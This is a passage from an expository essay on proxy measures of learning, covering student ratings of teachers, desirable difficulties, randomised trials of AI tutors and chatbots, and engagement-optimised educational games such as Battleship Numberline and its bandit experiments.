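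Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, a more ordinary setting than a military academy. They followed students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to a class in each course. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective, judged by their students' later grades, raised those grades by 0.086 standard deviations but received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, a drop that would move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got better ratings. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days.

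Braga and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which students like good grades and dislike effort:

satisfaction = grade − effort² / (2 × ability)

Suppose one teacher drills the class on exam questions, so that every student gets a grade of 1 without effort and has a satisfaction of 1. Another teaches the subject properly, and in the simplest case each student's grade equals their effort. Students of the second teacher are most satisfied when their effort equals their ability, and their satisfaction is then half their ability. A student with an ability of 1.5 would get a grade of 1.5 from the second teacher but a satisfaction of only 0.75, and so prefers the first teacher despite learning less from them. A student with an ability of 3 would have a satisfaction of 1.5 with the second teacher, and so prefers the second.

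The model predicts that classes with more able students will rate teachers more accurately, and at Bocconi, ratings were closer to teachers' estimated effectiveness in classes with more high-scoring students. A radio report from WUTC (2014) makes the stronger claim that such classes give highly skilled teachers high marks.

Trusting ratings does less harm than the correlations suggest, because one teacher has a limited effect on later results. The estimates above imply that appointing a teacher rated one standard deviation above average would lower later results by about 0.016 standard deviations at the Air Force Academy and about 0.04 at Bocconi. Teachers' effects add up over a degree, however. Bocconi students who always had teachers from the top 5% for effectiveness would finish 1.8 points ahead, on a 30-point scale, of those who always had teachers from the bottom 5%.

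### The case for ratings

Questionnaires are cheap and give students a say, and students seem well placed to judge the classes they attend. The main evidence for ratings comes from courses with a common exam and many sections, each with its own teacher. Researchers check whether the sections that rate their teachers highly also score highly on the exam.

Cohen combined 68 such studies in 1981 and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the overall rating of the instructor and exam results. Ratings of particular aspects of teaching seemed to correlate more strongly. Cohen found 0.50 for skill, and Feldman reported 0.57 for preparation and organisation in 1989. These findings supported using questionnaires with several items, and reviewers cited them for decades as proof that ratings measure good teaching.

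Uttl and colleagues attribute much of this to small studies, many of which had ten or fewer sections. With only five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Because journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published tend to overstate the link. Uttl and colleagues corrected for this in Cohen's and Feldman's data and in Clayson's 2009 meta-analysis, *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, then assembled a larger set of 97 studies.

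| Studies | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, overall instructor rating | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Clayson, overall instructor rating | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Uttl and colleagues, 34 studies that allowed for prior ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero, and Uttl and colleagues conclude that universities focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) reach the conclusion stated in the title of their observational study in medical education, *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*.

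Ratings probably predict results on the next exam slightly, so it seems too strong to conclude that the link is exactly zero. The correlation in Cohen's data is still 0.27 after correction, and ratings at both the Air Force Academy and Bocconi rose with results in the teacher's own course. The evidence that higher ratings predict worse later learning comes from only two institutions, but it is based on random assignment and the better measure of learning.

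Ratings may also reflect how well a teacher keeps students interested in a subject, which the Air Force data cannot show because everyone at the academy had to continue. *Professor Qualities And Student Achievement* (Hoffmann and Oreopoulos, 2009) studied first-year college students who were free to drop a course. According to Carrell and West, it found that the instructor's ratings made a difference to whether students dropped the course and whether they took more courses in the subject. A teacher who keeps students interested in mathematics may do more for them than one whose students quit. Braga and colleagues object that the students in the 2009 study partly chose their instructors, so the comparison may be biased.

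### How ratings can soften a course

Student ratings can make teaching less demanding only if they matter to teachers and easier courses get higher ratings. Teachers must then make their courses easier, or universities must favour teachers whose courses are already easy. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Nobody disputes that ratings matter. Universities use them to decide on hiring, promotion and merit pay.

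It is less certain that lenient grading raises ratings. Krautmann and Sander (1999), cited by Braga and colleagues, found that teachers who gave higher grades for the same learning received better ratings. But generous markers may also be friendlier or clearer, which could explain their ratings. At the Air Force Academy, ratings rose with grades even though professors had little control over their own students' marks, so students seem to reward exam success whether or not leniency produced it. None of these studies settles the matter, because none assigned strict and generous marking at random.

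There is better evidence that asking students for less effort raises ratings. The Harvard experiment randomly assigned the teaching method and kept the content the same, and students preferred the class that required less effort, even though they learned less in it. Because that result concerns effort in class, it doesn't show what happens when a teacher assigns less reading or homework.

The evidence that teachers adapt to student ratings is mostly indirect. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of the instructors who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. These reasons are self-reported, and complaints are not the same as low ratings. To show that ratings lead teachers to demand less of students, a university would have to randomly vary how much ratings count towards promotion, then follow the students into later courses.

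Softening could also happen without any teacher changing how they teach. In Braga and colleagues' model, each teacher has a fixed style, and a university that promotes teachers based on their ratings ends up with more who drill students for the exam. Students can have the same effect by choosing courses with popular lecturers.

Clayson found that older studies reported higher correlations between ratings and learning. This could be a sign of closed failure, in which pursuing a proxy makes it a worse measure, since ratings may have become a worse measure of learning as careers came to depend on them. But the largest studies in Clayson's data are recent and the older ones are mostly small, so the bias that Uttl and colleagues describe could also have produced the trend.

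Critics now mostly want ratings to count for less. *Why It Is Wrong to Use Student Evaluations of Professors* (Aloyo, 2023) argues that universities wrongly put teachers at risk of harm when they use ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in personnel decisions. In *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience* (Ad Hoc Committee on Student Perceptions of Teaching Effectiveness, 2026), a university committee proposed renaming the questionnaires to refer to students' perceptions rather than to an evaluation of teaching. A study summarised by Hamilton College (2025) recommends giving ratings less weight and combining several kinds of evidence.

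Ratings might reflect learning better if colleges asked for them later, after students had used the material in another course. But the Hamilton study found that when colleges wait until the following semester, fewer students reply, and the drop is especially large among final-year students.

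## Success during practice and success on a later test

A child can answer correctly in practice software without having learned anything lasting, so a log of right answers can overstate learning, even though it looks like a better signal than students' ratings of their teaching. The child may get the method from a hint or from an example seen two minutes earlier. In a block of ten multiplication exercises, the child also knows before reading each question that it calls for multiplication. A test six weeks later offers none of this support.

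Practice performance and learning can even move in opposite directions, because desirable difficulties cause mistakes during practice but improve later memory.

### Desirable difficulties

The term comes from the American psychologist Robert Bjork and covers several ways of practising. Spacing spreads practice over several days instead of one sitting. Interleaving mixes types of problem that a textbook would usually cover one at a time. In retrieval practice, learners recall material from memory instead of rereading it. Roediger and Karpicke tested retrieval practice with prose passages. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises their experiments as showing that rereading could produce better results on an immediate test, but retrieval practice produced better results on a delayed one.

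Interleaving can have a larger effect. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning*, taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. One group read the tutorial on each solid and did the problems on it before moving on to the next. The other group read all four tutorials first and did the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the first group got 89% of the problems right and the second group 60%. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% right and the second 63%.

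Students who practised in blocks could put numbers into the formula they had just read. Those with mixed problems had to work out which formula applied, as the test also required. This similarity gave the mixed group an advantage, but most exams and most uses of mathematics also require students to choose a method. A company that compared the two orders by practice scores would have chosen blocks, which produced scores 29 points higher in practice but 43 points lower on the later test.

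Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making things hard on yourself, but in a good way*, warn that difficulties become undesirable when learners lack the knowledge or skill to overcome them. Mixing four kinds of problem does little for a student who cannot yet solve any of them, and a child who recalls nothing has had no retrieval practice. To help learning, a difficulty must also involve what is being learned. The awkward delivery in the experiments on fluent lecturers did not improve students' memory. Low practice scores are therefore no better a target than high ones.

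### The Turkish high-school trial

Language models can widen the gap between success during practice and learning, because they can give students a whole solution on request. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the trial in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, held in autumn 2023, that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics in three grades.

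In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. Students then worked on practice problems, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards students' grades. Only the practice period differed between groups. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three versions:

- The control group had its textbook and notes.
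- The plain chatbot group also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with an instruction to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions.
- The tutor group had GPT-4 with a longer prompt, which contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. It told the model to ask for the student's own work first, to give small hints, and never to give the full solution.

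The main analysis left out the honours classes because the school had not assigned students to them at random. Outside graders marked both parts. For each version, the table shows the control group's average plus the version's estimated effect, as a percentage of the available marks.

| Group | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
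| Tutor with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. Both versions also narrowed the spread of practice marks within classes, but the spread of exam marks did not narrow significantly. A teacher who saw only the practice marks might have concluded that weaker students were catching up.

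Students took the exam without help at the end of the same session. They had no time to forget the material, so the trial measured unaided performance but not retention.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether the plain chatbot had its effect because students absorbed its mistakes or because they copied its answers without thinking. They asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors of method lowered students' marks on the affected practice problems, but the researchers found no significant effect on the matching exam problems. If students had absorbed a wrong method, they should have used it again in the exam. The logs are also evidence of copying, since 31% of students' first messages about a problem were "what is the answer?" or a close variant. By the fourth session, the most common first message in the tutor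 group was the student's own attempt.

Copying is the more convincing explanation, but the trial does not fully isolate it. The tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them, and no group had only one of these changes.

Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group or done worse on the exam, although they had done worse. Those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they hadn't. When asked how much exam time they would give up to have AI help, students in the plain chatbot group offered about 2 minutes more than the control group, and those in the tutor group offered almost 4 minutes more. As in the Harvard lecture experiment, students' impressions of their learning were a poor guide to their scores.

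### What an optimiser would have chosen

A company that ran this trial and recorded only practice scores would have picked the tutor from the three versions. This would have done no measurable harm, but the company could have advertised a 127% improvement that did not appear on the exam. If it had compared only the plain chatbot with no chatbot, it would have picked the chatbot and lowered exam scores. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, practice and exam scores are hackable across these three versions, because the plain chatbot group scored higher than the control group in practice and lower on the exam.

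The tutor's lead in practice also depended on the plain chatbot's mistakes. In a regression that accounts for the chatbot's error rate on each problem, the estimated gain in practice marks on a problem it always got right is 36 points with the plain chatbot and 34 with the tutor, a difference well within the margin of error. Students would therefore have scored about as well in practice with a chatbot that gave accurate answers on request as with the tutor that withheld them. Newer language models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a company looking at practice scores now has little reason to prefer the version with hints.

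An algorithm that could edit the tutor's prompt might go further. The prompt already contains full solutions, so the most direct way to raise practice scores would be to drop the rule against giving them to students. Nobody tested this version, but the plain chatbot's exam results suggest that it would harm learning. This would be softening through extra help, and each step towards it would look like better teaching in the practice data.

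### A physics tutor that raised learning

An AI tutor can also improve both learning and engagement. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in a Harvard physics course. Over two weeks, 194 students each studied one topic in class and another with the tutor. They learned significantly more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated.

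The tutor's design was similar to the Turkish one. According to the public broadcaster KQED, it was instructed to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students worked on the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The Turkish tutor also used teachers' material and asked students to make an attempt first.

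The main difference is what each tutor replaced. In Turkey, the tutor replaced a session of textbook practice after a teacher had explained the topic. At Harvard, the tutor taught the lesson itself. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers see the tutor's advantage in introducing students to challenging material. Students may gain more from explanations at their own pace when a topic is new than when they are reviewing it. Harvard undergraduates may also be more willing than high-school students to try a problem when an answer is easily available. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters.

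The Harvard trial also had no group with a plain chatbot, so it doesn't show that the careful design was necessary. Its test came immediately after the lesson, as *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) points out, so it did not measure retention. The result does show that engagement is not always a misleading measure of learning, because students felt more engaged in the lesson that taught them more.

### Unaided performance after brief AI help

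*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied adults instead of students and used a newer model that made few mistakes. It reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The AI groups worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had given it the solutions to the fraction problems. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

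| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that threshold by asking for answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a pre-test, and the difference in problems solved fell from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

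These results may reflect lower effort as much as lower skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people who had just received instant solutions may have been less willing to work out fractions by hand. Liu and colleagues consider this loss of persistence a harm in itself, because persistence matters for later learning. They acknowledge that they tested people immediately after the help ended, so the effect might not last beyond the session.

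In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar pre-test scores, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

### A test one week later

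Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, included a delayed test, which the other trials lacked. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly selected which students could use AI, which was nearly always ordinary ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay. The researchers had not told them to expect further tests.

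Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. The later estimate is less certain, since a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for around a fifth of their lead on it. Nobody broke the rules during the second test, so the later estimate doesn't have this problem.

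The essay results suggest why the quality of submitted work is a poor proxy for learning. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted students by how they had used AI. Students who only had it do the work for them submitted essays 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.14 standard deviations worse. Students who used it for explanations and feedback were 0.09 standard deviations ahead of the control group on the first essay and 0.23 ahead on the second. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first group had just six or seven students and they chose how to use AI. Even so, a company that compared these uses by the first essay would have favoured having AI do the work, although that group's advantage had disappeared a week later.

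Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model in which a student divides effort between reading, r, and writing, w. With most of its constants set to 1 for illustration, the model is:

knowledge: K = (1 + t)r + w

essay quality: Q = w + K

The parameter t measures how much AI explanations increase what the student gets from reading. The student chooses r and w to maximize K + Q minus a penalty for effort, (r² + w²)/2. If AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer affects Q, so K is the only reason to work. In the table, t is 0.5 when students use AI.

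| Use of AI | Reading effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Explanations only | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Explanations, and AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The same explanations are available in the last two rows, but a student who hands over the essay reads half as much and ends up knowing less than without AI. The student's own essay would have had a quality of 10.5, but in this example the student hands the work over once AI can produce an essay with a quality of about 7.4, because the saved effort makes up for the lower quality. As language models write better essays, more students will hand over their work, although better explanations raise the quality at which they do so. Rewarding knowledge more, for instance through an unaided test, also makes delegation less attractive.

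### How far the trials agree

Estimates of the average effect of AI help vary between trials. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised trials that compared AI with no AI and tested students without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The pool includes the Turkish trial and one in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, where eight weeks of lessons with a guided version of Google's Gemini raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations. The tools differ so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them, and most of the tests were not delayed in the sense used here.

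Evidence on how AI help is given is more consistent. Six experiments randomly varied how students were guided in using the same AI tool, for example by prompting the tool to withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four, steering students towards doing their own work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Of the other two, one found that a structured programming tutor gave no better results than ordinary ChatGPT, and the other found that written advice to language learners reduced copying but did not raise their exam scores.

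*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise found that AI access alone made no significant difference to unaided scores, which averaged 62% for learners who had AI while learning and 65% for those who did not. Metacognitive feedback, which directs learners' attention to how they think and learn, reduced requests for answers and raised unaided scores. A reward for effort had no significant effect on either measure.

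Studies with a longer gap between practice and test do not all favour AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 programming students who worked with AI scored 41% on a quiz about the session's content, compared with 53% for 26 who worked without it. The difference was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less but did not forget faster. Part of the quiz asked students to recall a line of their code, which is harder for anyone who did not write it. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse on a later test.

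The largest study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students who adopted AI scored higher on homework but lower on closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed. Contractor and Reyes add that the exam losses were concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who took as long as non-users scored the same as non-users.

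Time may explain much of the disagreement. At Middlebury, both groups worked for about 33 minutes, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, they could have used AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes therefore caution that their result does not mean wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

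## Playing time and the difficulty of the task

People who practise longer usually have more chance to learn, and one way to keep them practising is to make the task easier. Many psychologists and game designers have expected this to work only up to a point. According to the inverted-U hypothesis, people are most engaged by a moderately difficult task and lose interest if it becomes much easier or harder. If this is right, a company that maximises playing time will not end up with trivial exercises, because children would get bored and stop playing.

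A study of online chess players supported the idea, finding that they most enjoyed games they had only about a 20% chance of winning. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with a maths game and found almost the opposite.

### Battleship Numberline

In Battleship Numberline, children bomb targets by estimating positions on a number line. In the submarine version, the game gives a number, such as 20, and the child clicks where a hidden submarine must be on a line from 0 to 100. In the ship version, the ship is visible and the child types the number that matches its position. A hit earns a gold star. After a miss, the game shows how accurate the estimate was and gives corrective feedback. Nobody wins or loses, and children can stop whenever they like.

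The first experiment ran from December 2011 to March 2012 on BrainPop, a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8, and covered 10,478 sessions. The game randomly gave each session one of the two target types and one of three error tolerances. The tolerance is the largest error, as a share of the line's length, that still counts as a hit. If the target is 20, any estimate from 17 to 23 is a hit at a tolerance of 3%, and any estimate from 10 to 30 is a hit at 10%. All the sessions used the same 20 whole numbers in random order, and repeated them if the child kept playing.

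| Error tolerance | Success rate | Attempts per session | Answering time per session | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds | 78.8% |
| 5% | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds | 79.5% |
| 10% | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds | 79.6% |

Children with the largest targets made 35% more attempts than those with the smallest and spent 18% more time playing. Their accuracy was not significantly different, but the game counted more of their estimates as hits, so their success rate was more than twice as high.

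Children with larger targets played longer but probably saw less corrective feedback. Multiplying the averages gives about nine misses per session at the smallest target size and about six at the largest. This estimate is rough, because children who quit early may have missed more often than the rest.

The two engagement signals sometimes favored different target types. Children made more attempts with the submarine (17.0 against 12.2) but spent more time with the ship (73 seconds against 60), since typing takes longer than clicking. A company choosing between the two targets could therefore have reached a different decision depending on which signal it used. Lomas and colleagues combined the signals into one score, on which the target types did not differ significantly.

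Classroom experiments had found that children estimated better after 20 minutes of the game, but the average session in this experiment included little more than a minute of answering time. The experiment also counted sessions rather than children, and a child who disliked one version could quit and start again with another. The figures are therefore a good record of what children preferred but a poor one of how long each child practised in total.

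Across the six combinations of target type and tolerance, engagement rose linearly with the success rate. But even the easiest combinations had success rates below 70%, so the peak that the inverted-U hypothesis predicts could be at a higher success rate.

The second experiment, with 69,642 sessions in the spring of 2012, tested whether the game could become so easy that children would stop playing. The largest targets covered 40% of the line, twice as much as before, and time limits ranged from 2 to 30 seconds. The game also varied which numbers children got and in what order. The researchers used a four-question pre-test to divide players into high and low ability. They expected children to leave when the biggest targets made the game trivial, but children played longer as the targets grew. Longer time limits had the same effect, and the researchers' model never predicted that making the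 game easier would shorten play.

Children's playing time depended on more than success. When the game repeated a missed number immediately, children hit more targets but hardly played longer. High-ability children played longer with a mixed set of 45 fractions than with an easier set of 15, apparently because they liked the variety. Lomas and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data on success rates above 90%, so boredom may still set in at those rates.

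### Slower learning with larger targets

To test whether easy targets affected learning, the researchers looked at 1,392 players who had chosen decimals, received them in random order and made more than 30 attempts. They measured each attempt's error as the distance between the estimate and the true position, and learning as the fall in error over the first 30 attempts. They grouped the nine target sizes into small, medium and large. Error fell more slowly with larger targets, and a difference that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time if target size had no effect.

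This result is weaker than the results on playing time, mainly because of drop-out. A child who makes 30 attempts at a tiny target is probably more determined than one who makes 30 at a huge target. Lomas and colleagues used a pre-test of number skills to check whether differences in ability could explain the result. The share of low-ability players differed by only 2 percentage points between conditions, too little to explain it, but the pre-test did not measure determination. The error rates also come from the game itself, so they measure performance during practice, and there was no later test.

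The analysis also compared only the speed of learning, not the total. As in the earlier model of difficulty and minutes, slower learning could be worth accepting for a longer session. Learning curves like these plot error against the logarithm of the number of attempts, n, because early attempts usually bring the largest improvement:

total improvement = b × ln(n)

Here b is the speed of learning. The average numbers of attempts in the first experiment were 17.0 and 12.6, whose logarithms are 2.83 and 2.53, so 35% more attempts would bring only 12% more improvement at the same speed. If larger targets reduced b by more than about 11%, children would learn less in total despite playing longer. The averages come from whole numbers and the learning curves from decimals, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. It does show that when learning slows down with practice, longer play can make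 up for only a small loss of speed.

### The bandit and the enormous submarine

The same group then let an algorithm choose the design. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) compared bandit algorithms with random assignment. In a 2021 paper, Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi described what went wrong.

In the first test, researchers randomly assigned 10,832 players to one of three algorithms. Each algorithm tried six designs, which again combined two target types with three sizes, and all three found designs that children played more. The follow-up had 5,849 players and included some designs that the researchers considered "ridiculously bad", such as one with an enormous submarine. Some of the bad designs got the most play, so the algorithm gave them to most of the users. People began to phone in about bugs, and the researchers had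 to explain that the game was working as intended.

Each step was reasonable given the data. When a child opened the game, the algorithm chose a design. When the child stopped, the algorithm received a measure of how much the child had played, updated its estimate for that design, and chose a design for the next child. The 2021 paper describes this measure as the number of attempts in one place and as playing time in another.

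Suppose the normal submarine has averaged 15 attempts over 100 sessions and the enormous one has averaged 14 over 10 sessions. The next child to get the enormous submarine finds it funny and clicks carelessly 40 times. This raises its average to 180/11, or about 16.4, just as 40 careful estimates would, and puts it in the lead. If the algorithm chooses the leader nine times in ten, most of the following children get the enormous submarine too. Its average may fall again, but only if they play less.

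The reward left out several things the researchers wanted. Children were supposed to need some knowledge of numbers to hit a target, and the game was supposed to look as if it worked. Lomas and colleagues mention visual appeal as one of these implicit goals, and say they noticed such goals only when they saw a version that violated them. They had a screen that showed how each design was scoring but not what it looked like.

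The first test also rewarded play, but it did not cause this problem because all six of its designs were sensible. The algorithm could at worst choose the least useful one. Adding absurd designs let the algorithm increase play without preserving the point of the game. This was an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

Lomas and colleagues suggest that they could have optimised for accuracy and attempts together, but this might not have helped. If accuracy means the share of hits, an enormous submarine increases both measures. If it means closeness to the true position, the first number-line experiment found no significant difference between target sizes, so the number of attempts would probably have determined which size the system chose. A reward based on improvement over the session would have been closer to what the researchers wanted. Both papers instead stress that people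 need to check what such a system is optimising.

Nobody measured learning during the bandit tests, so they do not show that children learned less from the enormous submarine. The researchers say only that children may have played it for so long because it was absurdly easy. Its oddness may also have attracted them.

Bandit algorithms can use rewards other than playing time. Schmucker, Shah and Mitchell (2025) built a tutoring system that uses data from a million students to learn which hint or other help to give after a wrong answer. They evaluated 43,000 such forms of help and found that the best choices for getting students to answer correctly differed from the best ones for getting them to complete the session. Their algorithm therefore selects a suitable objective for each question.

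### Easier practice in other software

In an experiment with Math Garden, a Dutch practice site, children given easier exercises learned more. *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (2013) reports on 207 children in grades 3 to 6 over six weeks. One group did not use the software, and the other three used it with different preset success rates. Children with higher success rates attempted more problems and improved more on mathematics tests taken before and after the programme. Anxiety about mathematics fell equally in all the groups, including the one without the software, so the easier exercises did not seem to improve learning by reducing anxiety. The paper suggests that success led children to practise more, which improved their performance.

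This is an example of a useful simplification. The result is more informative about learning than the result from the Battleship subset, because the children took tests outside the practice sessions and the researchers didn't limit the comparison to those who had practised most. It shows that the larger number of problems more than made up for any loss in learning per problem, but not that each easier problem taught as much as a harder one.

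Geography practice produced different results. In *Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*, Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016) compared four target error rates, from 5% to 50%, on an open website where people learn the locations of countries and cities. About 89% of learners in the easiest condition gave at least ten answers, compared with 81% in the hardest, but about 26% in every condition reached 100 answers. The harder questions led to better long-term engagement and better learning. A company that judged the versions by the first ten answers would have chosen the easiest one.

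The type of knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. A child who can already multiply may get faster by doing more easy multiplication, but someone who knows where France is gains little from finding it again. The geography site also had mostly casual visitors, whereas the children in the Math Garden experiment took part in a six-week programme. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

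Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Should We Give Learners Control Over Item Difficulty?* (2017), let some learners set the difficulty. The site randomly assigned about 85,000 people to one of three versions. One version asked after every ten questions whether the next ones should be easier or harder, and adjusted the target error rate accordingly. A placebo version asked the same question but ignored the answer. The third version did not ask. The site chose every tenth question at random, whatever the learner's settings, and the researchers used only those questions so that they could compare learning fairly.

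Control over difficulty made little difference overall, partly because most people never answered the question about difficulty. Being asked put some learners off, and the benefit of adjusting the difficulty did not clearly outweigh this. Among learners who asked for easier questions, though, those who got them practised longer but learned more slowly than those in the placebo group. Learners who preferred harder questions learned faster when they got them. These subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the overall one, because learners whose questions have already become easier may stop asking for easier ones, so the groups in the two versions may not match exactly.

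Requests for harder questions were also an unreliable signal. Many learners who had just got nearly everything wrong asked for much harder questions, which Papoušek and Pelánek interpret as irony from people who had lost interest. An algorithm that followed these requests would make the exercises even less suitable.

Outside education, making a game easier can also bring in money. In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) studied about 330,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. The players had all passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, so the company feared losing them. The company made the boards easier for a randomly chosen 42% of these players by putting more pieces of the same colour next to each other.

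On the first day, players with easier boards won 51% of their rounds, compared with 37% for the others, and played about 6.8 rounds instead of 5.6. About 32% returned the next day, compared with 29.5%. After a month, they had played roughly ten more rounds on average. They also spent more money. The company had not expected this, because it sold aids for difficult levels. Players with easier boards were less likely to use aids in any given round, but they played more rounds, and when they reached a barrier that makes players wait five days, they were more likely to pay to pass it.

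This makes a puzzle game a better product, since the game isn't meant to teach. For a free learning app with a similar business model, the result suggests that easier exercises could increase both revenue and playing time, although the trial covered only players who were already disengaging. The app would then have a financial reason to keep making exercises easier even after its users began to learn less.

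### Choice, novelty and suspense

Unlike the children in the number-line game, the chess players had chosen their opponents. Lomas's later work, *Is difficulty overrated?*, tested whether choice mattered, using 10,472 sessions of an educational game in which some players chose their own level and others received one at random. Moderately difficult levels were the most motivating for players who chose, while the easiest were the most motivating for those who had no choice. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who choose a hard level may be keener or more skilled. Still, the result for assigned levels, where the easiest again motivated players most, is relevant to adaptive software because it usually assigns difficulty without asking.

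Two further experiments varied other features that often accompany difficulty. In one, with 5,065 players, a moderate amount of novelty motivated players most, so the inverted U appeared for novelty rather than difficulty. In the other, with 6,511 players, suspense in close games increased motivation. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, had similarly found that players of a competitive video game felt most competent when they won by a wide margin but enjoyed close games more, because these were more suspenseful. Lomas, in *Design Fellow at UC San Diego*, a summary of this research, proposes replacing the designer's motto "not too hard, not too easy" with "Not too hard, not too boring."

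Designers can use these findings to keep people playing without making the exercises easier. A game can offer more varied fractions or a close race against an opponent and still require accurate estimates. These features may or may not help people learn, since a race can also encourage guessing.

Asking more of players does not always drive them away, either. Kellogg Insight's *Education and Entertainment* (2026) describes experiments by Jensen, Martin and Smilowitz with PowerZ, a mobile game for children aged six to twelve that mixes adventure with lessons. In one experiment, some players could skip a maths minigame, some got a reward for playing it, and others had to play it to continue the story. Players who had to play it did not leave at a higher rate, and they went on to use more of the game's other educational content. This may be partly because the game places its educational activities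 close together, so these players were already near the others. The researchers tracked where players spent their time but did not measure what they learned.

### Work at the pupil's own level

The strongest case for giving pupils easier work comes from India. Mindspark is adaptive software that tests what a pupil can do and then sets exercises at that level, even if it is several years below the pupil's school grade. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) evaluated it with 619 pupils in Delhi, most of them in grades 6 to 9. The average sixth-grader in the study was about two and a half grades behind in mathematics. A lottery gave about half the pupils free places at after-school centres, where each session consisted of 45 minutes with the software and 45 minutes of small-group teaching.

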